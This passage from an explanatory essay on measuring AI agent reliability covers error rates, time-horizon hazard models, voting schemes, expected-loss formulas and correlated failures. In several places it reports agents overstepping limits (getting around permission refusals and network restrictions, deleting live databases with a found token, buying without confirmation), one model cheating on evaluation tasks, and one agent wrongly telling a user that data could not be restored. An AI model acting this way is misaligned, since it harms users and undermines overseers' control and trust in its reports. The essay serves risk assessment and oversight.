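| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

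The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions to a fifth without any change to the model. An error rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, and a customer who changes the instructions may change the rate. The zeros are hard to interpret because OpenAI's table doesn't include the number of tasks. OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

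Error rates depend just as much on the choice of test. When a second model refused permission for an action, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 5% of runs. When the software gave a warning, such as an "access denied" message, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. OpenAI notes that most of those situations had low stakes.

Harmful actions in tests have quickly become rarer, while consistency has improved slowly. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the failure rate on a test of destructive actions fell from 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. That is an improvement of about one and a half nines. Companies can train directly against known kinds of dangerous behaviour, so the rate of harmful actions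 in ordinary work may have fallen by less.

Data from companies' own staff comes closer to ordinary use. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks and looked for misaligned behaviour, such as using privileged access without clear approval. It flagged about 53% fewer cases at severity 3 or above for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement of about a third of a nine in reliability. OpenAI calls the overall prevalence "very low", but cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers'.

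Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The monitoring covered the company's internal traffic, which included some test transcripts. A completion is one output from the model and may contain several tool calls or none. In one case, the model used a command-line tool to open a web page despite an instruction not to, and didn't tell the user. In another, a network restriction stopped the attempt.

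At a rate of 0.01%, ten million completions a day would include a thousand such attempts. The true number could be higher, since the monitor may miss some and customers may use the model differently from Anthropic's staff. The figure also leaves out ordinary mistakes, such as emailing the wrong customer while following all restrictions.

### How many nines the evidence supports

Reliability engineers usually ask for the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't calculate this for agents, because agents face an open-ended range of tasks and researchers haven't agreed on what counts as a failure. The table below therefore gives the number of nines separately for each behaviour and setting.

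| Behaviour | Setting | Unit | Best measured rate | Nines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing the task | Princeton's two benchmarks, 15 models | Task | 80% | 0.7 |
| Breaking no rule | Princeton's tests, 15 models | Task | 99% | 2 |
| Making no unauthorised transaction | Deliberately treacherous office tasks, GPT-6 Astra with the confirmation policy | Task | 95.7% | 1.4 |
| Avoiding destructive failures | Test of destructive actions, Claude Mythos Preview | Test case | 99.2% | 2.1 |
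| Not trying to get around restrictions | Anthropic's internal traffic, Claude Opus 5 | Completion | Over 99.99% | Over 4 |

None of these measurements shows that agents reach five nines of reliability on accidental errors, such as a wrong refund or a deleted directory. Reliability per action may well be higher than the two nines the best agent achieved per task, because a task contains many actions. If 1% of runs contain one breach each and a run has 40 actions, one action in 4,000 is a breach, which is about 3.6 nines. Ten million actions a day would then include 2,500 breaches. These figures are only illustrative, because they combine a breach rate from benchmark tasks with the session length of a coding agent.

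Task failure rates are even less suitable as estimates of harm. A wrong answer on GAIA hurts nobody, and if an airline agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer can ask again. An agent can also complete a task and do damage on the way, for example by showing a customer's details to a stranger before changing the booking correctly. Harm also depends on which actions go wrong. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample as irreversible, so an agent could fail often but make few irreversible mistakes, or it could make most of its mistakes on those calls.

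The most accurate agent on Princeton's tracker fails 20% of its tasks. If a fleet of agents with that failure rate took ten million actions a day, at 40 actions per task, it would fail 50,000 tasks a day. The failure rate doesn't show whether ten of those failures cost someone money or ten thousand did. Multiplying it by the ten million actions to predict two million harmful actions a day would be a mistake, because it measures failed tasks, not harmful actions.

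## Errors that accumulate within one long task

A fleet has the same expected number of errors whether it splits its actions into many short runs or a few long ones, but the amount of spoiled work can be very different. Suppose the fleet that makes about 100 errors in ten million actions a day splits those actions into 250,000 runs of 40. About 100 of the runs will contain an error. If it instead splits them into ten runs of a million actions, each run has ten errors on average and a chance of only e^(−10), or 0.005%, of having none, so all ten will almost certainly contain an error.

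In the short runs, a wrong refund to one customer does not affect other customers' refunds. Within one long run, later work often builds on earlier work. If an agent misreads the date format at the start of a database migration and nobody notices, every record it converts afterwards may be wrong.

### The chance of a clean run

Suppose a task needs n steps, each an action or a piece of reasoning between actions, and all of them have to be right. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of p per step, the chance of completing them all without an error is (1 − p)^n, just as for a fleet's actions. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting through 100 steps without an error.

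| Success per step | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | Length with an even chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 37% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% | Practically 0% | 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 37% | Practically 0% | 6,900 steps |
| 99.999% | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% | 69,000 steps |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% | 37% | 690,000 steps |

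An agent has an even chance of completing a million steps without an error if its per-step error rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^1,000,000 = 1/2. That makes p about ln(2)/1,000,000, or 0.7 errors per million steps, which is slightly better than 99.9999% reliability. For a 99% chance of an error-free run, the error rate would have to be about one per hundred million steps.

Under the same formula, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of task that an agent has an even chance of completing, from 69 steps to 138. On a test of single steps, the score rises by only half a percentage point. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

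### Ord's half-life model

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so researchers measure their length in other ways, such as the time a human expert would need. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, used this measure to introduce the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. Agents usually finish several times faster than the expert would. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

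*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) suggests a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. An agent's hazard, which is its chance of failing at the next moment if it hasn't failed already, may be roughly constant for each minute the task would take a human. If so, the success rate falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

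If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), which gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32T, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32, and the 99% horizon should be about T/69. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise.

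Ord used the model to estimate how quickly reliability would improve. If horizons double every seven months, they grow tenfold in about two years, so each extra nine of reliability on tasks of a fixed length (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) also takes about two years.

### A test on Claude Opus 4.5

Later measurements fit a constant hazard less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's first result for the model was a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. A constant hazard predicts a ratio of 0.32, which would put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

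However, the two horizons aren't independent measurements, as METR (2026) points out in a note on the method's limitations. METR fits one curve to all of a model's results and reads both horizons from it. The curve gives the probability of success on a task of length t as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply it falls as tasks get longer. The ratio between the horizons is (1/4)^(1/β), so a ratio of 0.09 means only that the fitted curve was shallow, with β around 0.6.

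A few failures on very easy tasks can make the curve shallow. METR (2026) showed this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans also tend to lower the 80% horizon, and until March 2026 a mistake in METR's fitting procedure made every curve slightly too shallow.

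METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists the following horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
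| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

The ratio for Opus 4.5 has nearly doubled, but it is still only about half of what a constant hazard predicts. The 95% interval for its 80% horizon is wide, from 21 to 105 minutes, and includes the 95 minutes that a constant hazard would now predict. All six ratios are below 0.32, which is better evidence against a constant hazard across the suite. But the models attempted the same tasks, so a flaw in the tasks could have lowered all six.

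METR's suite has too few long tasks for the strongest models, so METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR also couldn't produce a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

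### Hamilton's Weibull model

Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which lets the hazard change as a task goes on. The chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−(t/λ)^κ), where λ sets the time scale and κ determines whether the hazard rises or falls. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the model is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has completed the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second.

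Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, typically between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. When κ is 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the task doubles in length, and the 80% horizon is 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is close to most of the ratios in the table.

Ord accepted this result and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all. The early result for Opus 4.5 still puzzled him. The wide gap between its horizons suggested a κ as low as a human's, but Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other models. METR's later figures have a much smaller gap, so noise probably explains part of the puzzle.

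For a company whose agents mostly do short tasks, the choice of hazard model matters a great deal. Suppose an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours does a task that would take a person three minutes. With a constant hazard, it fails 0.7% of the time. With a κ of 0.6, it fails 4.3% of the time, about six times as often. Cutting failures tenfold on a short task would also require the horizon to grow about 46-fold with a κ of 0.6, compared with tenfold under a constant hazard. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR measured for models released since 2023, that would take two years instead of 14 months.

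We can't tell from the data which curve is right at such high success rates. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for another seven. Yet according to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, and he calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain". METR estimates that measuring them would require about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% broken or wrongly scored.

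### Easy and hard tasks in one average

An apparent decline in the hazard may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours.

| Human time needed | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
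| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 minutes | 63% | 97% | 80% |
| 3 hours | 12.5% | 88% | 50% |

The 80% horizon is 0.22 times the 50% horizon, well below the 0.32 for each kind of task separately. On longer tasks, most of the agent's successes are on the easy kind, so the average hazard falls. Someone who saw only the averages might conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. Every model in the table of horizons meets this condition, so the curves neither support nor rule out Hamilton's suggestion that agents get better over the course of a task. The low κ for humans has a similar problem, because METR's human results combine people of different ability.

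Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every task, six runs would all succeed or all fail on only about 3% of tasks.

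Repeating the same task can help separate the two explanations. If each task has a constant hazard, two successful runs of the same one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. If the hazard falls within a task, failure is less likely in the second hour of a long run than in the first hour of a new one, so two successful one-hour runs are less likely than one successful two-hour run.

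Zhao applied this test to METR's data and did not find a falling hazard for any model. In the enlarged suite, two successes on a one-hour task were typically about as likely as one success on a 1.6-hour task, which suggests a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the evidence for a rising hazard was no longer significant for any leading model. The test also assumes that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao, the preprint's only author, relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code.

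Even a clear result would have two possible explanations. An agent's early mistakes might make later ones more likely, or long tasks might be harder for agents than the time humans take to do them suggests. To tell these apart, researchers need to test the same task at several lengths.

### Errors that lead to more errors

To study execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Models still failed when simple tasks became longer. They were also more likely to make a mistake when their earlier mistakes were still in the context, the text that a model reads before it writes its next output. The length of the context alone didn't explain this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models were still affected, but letting models reason before answering reduced the effect.

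Suppose an agent's error rate is 1% per step until its first error and 5% afterwards. Its chance of finishing 100 steps without an error is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%, because the higher rate applies only after the first error. But the average number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.5, and the extra errors all fall in runs that already contain one. A company that measures the error rate in short runs will underestimate the rate in long ones.

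*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested 19 models on long document-editing jobs in 52 professional fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content, and the other models did worse.

Laban and colleagues found that errors were sparse but severe, so the 25% loss over 20 interactions did not build up evenly at about 1.4% of the remaining content each time. Two bad edits that each ruined 13% of what was left would produce about the same total, and a user who checked a few edits at random could easily miss both. The 25% is a share of the document, so converting it into an error rate per action requires knowing how many actions each interaction involved. Newer models may do better.

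### Recovery

Agents can often correct their mistakes, so their chance of a correct result can be higher than the formula for a clean run gives. Suppose an agent gets 1% of steps wrong but corrects nine out of ten of those errors before they do any damage. Its rate of uncorrected errors is 0.1%, and its chance of a correct result after 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors and corrected none.

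METR attributes the growth in AI time horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Humans may still be better at adapting. Ord noted that people succeeded on about half of METR's tasks that took an hour and a half. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. They may have corrected more of their earlier errors, or the most able people may have accounted for a larger share of the successes on longer tasks.

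An agent can repair an error only if it detects it. A mistyped command usually produces an error message, so the agent can try again. If the agent drops a clause from a contract while reformatting it, no error message appears. Errors are therefore harder to recover from in document editing than in coding with good automated tests. A check against the original document could reveal the missing clause, but someone has to build that check into the work.

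Self-conditioning adds another difficulty, because an agent that continues after a mistake usually has the mistake in its context. *LEAD* (2026) describes one remedy, in which the model receives only the current state of a puzzle and returns one move and the resulting state. Its earlier errors can't influence it through the context. But it also can't see how the puzzle reached that state, so if an earlier step went wrong, it will continue from the wrong position.

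### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) combined isolated steps with voting. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. The system, MAKER, made every move correctly.

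MAKER gives each step to a separate agent and collects several answers to it. It discards answers that show warning signs and counts the rest as votes. The first answer to get k votes ahead wins, and the system moves on to the next step. If k is 3, an answer can win by 3 votes to 0 or by 4 to 1, but not by 3 to 1.

The effect of this rule is easiest to calculate if there are only two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability p. For any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead and is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. The odds of the right answer winning are therefore (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. The table applies this to the 20-disk puzzle for a hypothetical model that gets 99% of single steps right.

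| Lead needed (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of a clean run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Requiring one answer to lead by four votes takes just over four votes per step on average, so a model that is 99% reliable on each step could reach nearly 99.999999% at about four times the cost. Each extra vote in the required lead cuts the error rate by a factor of 99, so a task a million times longer would need a lead only about three votes larger.

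The Tower of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A simple known procedure gives the next move, and the positions of the disks contain nearly all the information an agent needs. Each step has a short correct answer, so software can easily tell whether two votes agree. By contrast, two coding agents might fix the same bug in different but equally good ways, and a simple count would treat their answers as opposing votes.

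Much of the work that companies want agents to do is also harder to divide. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. An agent that saw only the current state of the code might repeat a failed fix. A company can still have agents vote on individual decisions within such a task, as long as they vote before any of them acts. For example, four agents can vote on whether to give a refund, and the software can then issue it once. If each agent issued the refund itself, the customer would be paid four times.

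The calculation also depends on the votes being independent. If most copies of a model choose the same wrong move in one position, extra votes make that move more likely to win, and one such position among the million is enough to make the run fail.

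## From an error to a harm

A fleet that takes ten million actions a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong makes a thousand errors a day, but many of them may cost nobody anything. To estimate losses rather than errors, an operator can multiply five factors:

expected loss = N × s × p × u × L

| Factor | Meaning | How an operator could measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Volume, the number of actions in a day | Count the tool calls in the log |
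| s | Share of actions that are consequential, meaning that they could cause a loss if wrong | Sort a random sample of calls by what they affect and whether anyone can undo them |
| p | Error rate on consequential actions | Have experts review a random sample of those actions |
| u | Probability that nobody catches an error or undoes it before it causes a loss | Plant known errors and count how many get through |
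| L | Average loss from an error that gets through | Add up refunds, claims and hours of repair work |

Without L, the product is the expected number of harms. The factors don't need to be independent, but p must cover only consequential actions, u only errors on those actions, and L only errors that got through.

The factor u is probably the hardest to measure, because errors that someone catches often leave no record. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, Srivastava (2026) suggests causing the same failures with and without a safeguard. In his invented example, harm follows in 12 of 40 trials without the safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. That looks like a 96% reduction, but the samples are small. Comparing the highest plausible rate with the safeguard to the lowest plausible rate without it supports a reduction of only 59%.

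A safeguard that acts after an error must detect it, respond in time and contain the damage. If a monitor detects 99% of wrong payments but staff stop only half of those before the money leaves, just over half of all wrong payments still go through.

The errors that a check misses may also be the expensive ones. Suppose nine wrong refunds cost $10 each and a tenth costs $10,000. A check that catches only the nine small ones catches 90% of the errors but less than 1% of the loss. Srivastava includes in L only the loss beyond what would have happened without the AI, since human staff also refund the wrong customers.

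### A worked example

If consequential means irreversible, a fleet that takes ten million actions a day takes 80,000 consequential ones, based on Anthropic's figure of 0.8%. At an error rate of one in 10,000, the fleet gets eight of them wrong a day. A check that catches 90% of those errors leaves 0.8 a day, or about 290 a year. The table shows the effect of changing one factor at a time.

| Change | Uncaught irreversible errors per year |
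| --- | --- |
| None | 290 |
| Volume rises to 100 million actions a day | 2,900 |
| Irreversible share doubles to 1.6% | 580 |
| Error rate falls to one in 100,000 | 29 |
| Check catches 99% | 29 |
| Check catches 80% | 580 |
| Check catches 50% | 1,500 |
| No check | 2,900 |

Improving a check so that it catches 99% of errors rather than 90% therefore has the same effect as cutting the agent's error rate tenfold. If the catch rate falls from 90% to 80%, twice as many errors get through.

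The example assumes that agents get irreversible actions wrong as often as reversible ones. The error rate for irreversible actions may be lower, because developers can train agents to take extra care with payments or tell them to ask first, as OpenAI's confirmation policy does. It may also be higher, because an agent can often correct a reversible mistake on a second try but can't take back an email sent to the wrong address.

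The overall error rate is a poor guide to how many errors fall on irreversible actions. The fleet makes a thousand errors a day. If all of them fell on irreversible actions, 100 a day would get past the check, and if none did, the number would be zero. Even if irreversible actions went wrong ten times as often as the others, the overall rate would rise only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.07 in 10,000. An operator therefore has to measure the error rate for irreversible actions separately.

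Reversible actions can also cause harm if nobody reverses them. In the example, they account for 992 of the thousand daily errors. If people undid 99% of those, about ten a day would remain, many more than the 0.8 irreversible ones, though each reversible error might do less harm. Srivastava therefore sorts actions into four classes: those with no external effect, those software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse.

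### Failure and propagation

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, separate the probability of a failure from the probability that it turns into harm. Their formula for the expected loss per decision is

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability of a failure, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm at automation level A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of a harm. They correspond to p, u and L. The formula follows from assuming that harm never occurs without a failure and that the level of automation doesn't affect how often failures occur.

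The automation level runs from 0 to 1. It is the highest of three scores, which measure how much the system decides on its own, how hard it is for people to override and how slowly they detect its failures. A system that needs human approval can therefore count as highly automated if its failures go unnoticed for weeks.

If every failed output that the system carries out causes harm, P(H | F, A) is the probability that the system carries out a failed output. Operators can measure this probability much more easily than they can measure harm. But it will be too high an estimate of P(H | F, A) wherever people can repair the damage afterwards, for example by recovering a mistaken refund.

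Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month and makes a technical error on 3% of them. They assume that 85% of the errors take effect under almost full automation, which gives 25.5 harmful incidents a month, and that 15% take effect when humans review larger loans, which gives 4.5. At $50,000 per incident, review cuts the expected monthly loss from $1,275,000 to $225,000. The reduction of $1,050,000 is far more than the $100,000 they allow for the cost of the reviewers. They chose all these numbers for illustration, including the share of errors that the reviewers catch.

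Their real example is much weaker. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 0.9 probability that a failure causes harm, then calculate that the probability of failure was 0.98. However, the formula gives an average loss over many decisions, and one disaster can't show how often such failures occur.

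Srivastava and Sah also argue that companies with highly automated systems should shift spending from better models to better controls. The formula alone doesn't support this, because halving either probability halves the expected loss, so the better investment is in whichever probability is cheaper to halve. In their own calculations for Knight Capital, better testing would have cut the loss by 90% and better oversight by 83%.

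The two assumptions can also fail. A fully automated system may fail less often because the company tests it more thoroughly, or more often because it handles more work and so meets more unusual cases. Srivastava's R-BED drops the assumption that automation leaves the failure rate unchanged, and treats harm from misuse and from correct behaviour separately. For example, a refund agent that perfectly follows an unfair policy harms customers without making an error. There is no evidence from real deployments that either framework predicts losses or improves decisions.

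### Three incidents

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to make no changes, but nothing prevented it from running destructive commands. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered databases. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently, even though the error was reversible.

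In response, Replit began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which reduces a different factor, the share of an agent's actions that can damage live data.

OpenAI's Operator agent made a much smaller mistake earlier that year. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, with a credit card he had saved on a grocery site. OpenAI says Operator is supposed to ask before any purchase, so the check failed. The company told Fowler it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". He learned of the purchase from his card company's alert, too late to prevent it. The eggs arrived, and Fowler mentions no refund. The loss was small only because eggs are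 cheap, and the same missed confirmation could have cost far more on a travel site.

The third incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and the backups stored on the same volume.

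Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says that it did, but concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, with this token, a single wrong action during a routine job could destroy live data. Railway's software also deleted the data without asking for confirmation.

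If someone had made the same deletion through Railway's website, they would have had 48 hours to undo it. The API that the agent used deleted the volume immediately, though Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Whether an action is reversible can therefore depend on how the agent carries it out, and someone who classified tool calls by reading them might easily misclassify this one.

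Railway eventually recovered all the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane whether it would. In the meantime, he restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving at rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and he spent a day helping the companies rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a similar case from November 2026, in which Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor recovered them only because Dropbox kept old versions where the agent couldn't reach them. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, the loss of months of work. Such reports help identify weak safeguards but can't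 provide a value for u, because few people report errors they quietly undid.

### Human approval at high volume

An operator could ask people to approve every irreversible action. In the worked example, that means 80,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, they would take 667 hours, or a full day's work for 83 people. Approving all ten million actions would take more than 10,000 people.

Each reviewer would see 960 requests a day, and a wrong one about every ten working days. Someone who approved everything without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time, so it would be easy to stop paying attention. If careful reviewers caught 90% of the wrong requests but also blocked 1% of the correct ones, together they would block about seven wrong requests and 800 correct ones a day. Colleagues would soon learn to treat a block as a false alarm and press for faster approval.

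Srivastava and Sah cite older research documenting automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, in aviation, medicine and process control. The evidence on AI agents is thinner. According to CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users are more likely than new users to let the agent act without approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual. These users may have grown careless or replaced routine approval with more selective supervision. Anthropic would need to know how many errors they missed to tell which.

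Watching an agent and interrupting it works well when the agent spends an hour rewriting code that someone can restore. Supervision like this would hardly have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

Srivastava proposes measuring how well approval works by planting errors among the requests at a realistic workload. The operator would then count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many correct actions they block. This test can overstate how well reviewers perform, because they will probably be more alert if one request in 20 contains a planted error than if real errors turn up once in 10,000.

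Operators can also reduce the number of approval requests by making more actions reversible. Railway delays deletions by 48 hours, so a customer can undo a wrong one without having to approve every deletion in advance, provided somebody notices it within that time.

### Rare large losses

An average loss can be a poor guide to the loss in any one year. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 uncaught errors cost $100 and the other one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,100, so the 290 uncaught errors in the worked example would cost about $320,000 a year on average, but almost no year would cost close to that amount. If the errors are independent, about three years in four would include no million-dollar error and cost about $29,000, while the rest would cost at least $1 million.

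After a typical first year, the operator would estimate the average loss at $100 per error, an eleventh of the true figure. A company with $500,000 in reserve might then think it was safe and go bankrupt in its first bad year. Knight Capital came close to bankruptcy when 45 minutes of faulty trading used up nearly all its capital.

Srivastava therefore separates expected loss from two other measures. One is tail loss, such as the average loss over the worst 5% of years, which is about $1.8 million in this example. Calculating it requires a reliable estimate of how likely losses of each size are, which an operator with only a few years of records rarely has. The other is stressed loss, the damage in a severe but plausible scenario that the operator describes in advance. The operator doesn't have to estimate the scenario's probability. PocketOS, for example, could have asked how its customers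 would hand out cars on a Saturday morning if the booking database and its backups disappeared together.

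## Failures that share a cause or cluster on certain inputs

Whether errors are independent doesn't affect their expected number, but it can greatly affect how many occur on the worst day and how much a second check helps.

Two errors A and B are independent if P(A | B) = P(A), meaning that B happening doesn't change the probability of A. Agents' errors may not be independent because they can share a cause, as when a faulty update makes thousands of copies go wrong on the same afternoon. Errors can also cluster on certain inputs. An agent might read nearly every invoice correctly but misread every one with a particular layout. In maths tests by Kim and colleagues, most of one model's errors on a problem occurred when one fraction was 2/7. An attacker can also look for inputs that make an agent fail and send it those.

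### Two fleets with the same average

Fleet A and fleet B each take ten million actions a day and average ten errors a day. In fleet A, every action has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. Fleet B normally makes no errors, but each day there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fault that makes one in a thousand of that day's actions go wrong.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
| --- | --- | --- |
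| Average errors per day | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a day without errors | 0.005% | 99.9% |
| Typical worst day in 1,000 | About 22 errors | About 10,000 errors |
| Standard deviation of the daily count | 3 | 316 |
| Likely result of a one-day test | 4 to 16 errors | No errors |

Fleet A has an error-free day about once in 60 years. Someone who tested both fleets for a day would almost certainly prefer fleet B. A month of testing would have a 97% chance of finding no errors in fleet B, and a year would have a 69% chance. Testing more actions per day wouldn't help, because on a good day every action would be correct.

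In fleet B, one error raises the chance that any other action that day is wrong from one in a million to one in a thousand. The correlation between two actions on the same day is still only about 0.001. It has a large effect because ten million actions form about 50 trillion pairs. The variance of the daily count is the sum of the N actions' own variances, each p(1 − p), plus a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs, where ρ is the correlation:

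variance = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With ten million actions and a correlation of 0.001, the bracketed term is about 10,000. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is about 100 times as large as in fleet A.

If every error costs $100 to fix, the two fleets cost the same in the long run. But if the company has staff to repair 50 errors a day, fleet A will almost never exceed that limit, while fleet B's bad day will leave 9,950 customers waiting. However, fleet B's errors are easier to stop. An operator who notices the fault within an hour and shuts the fleet down will have about 400 errors instead of 10,000, which cuts the long-run average from ten a day to 0.4. Shutting down fleet A after an error would prevent very little, because its errors are unrelated.

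### The beta-factor model

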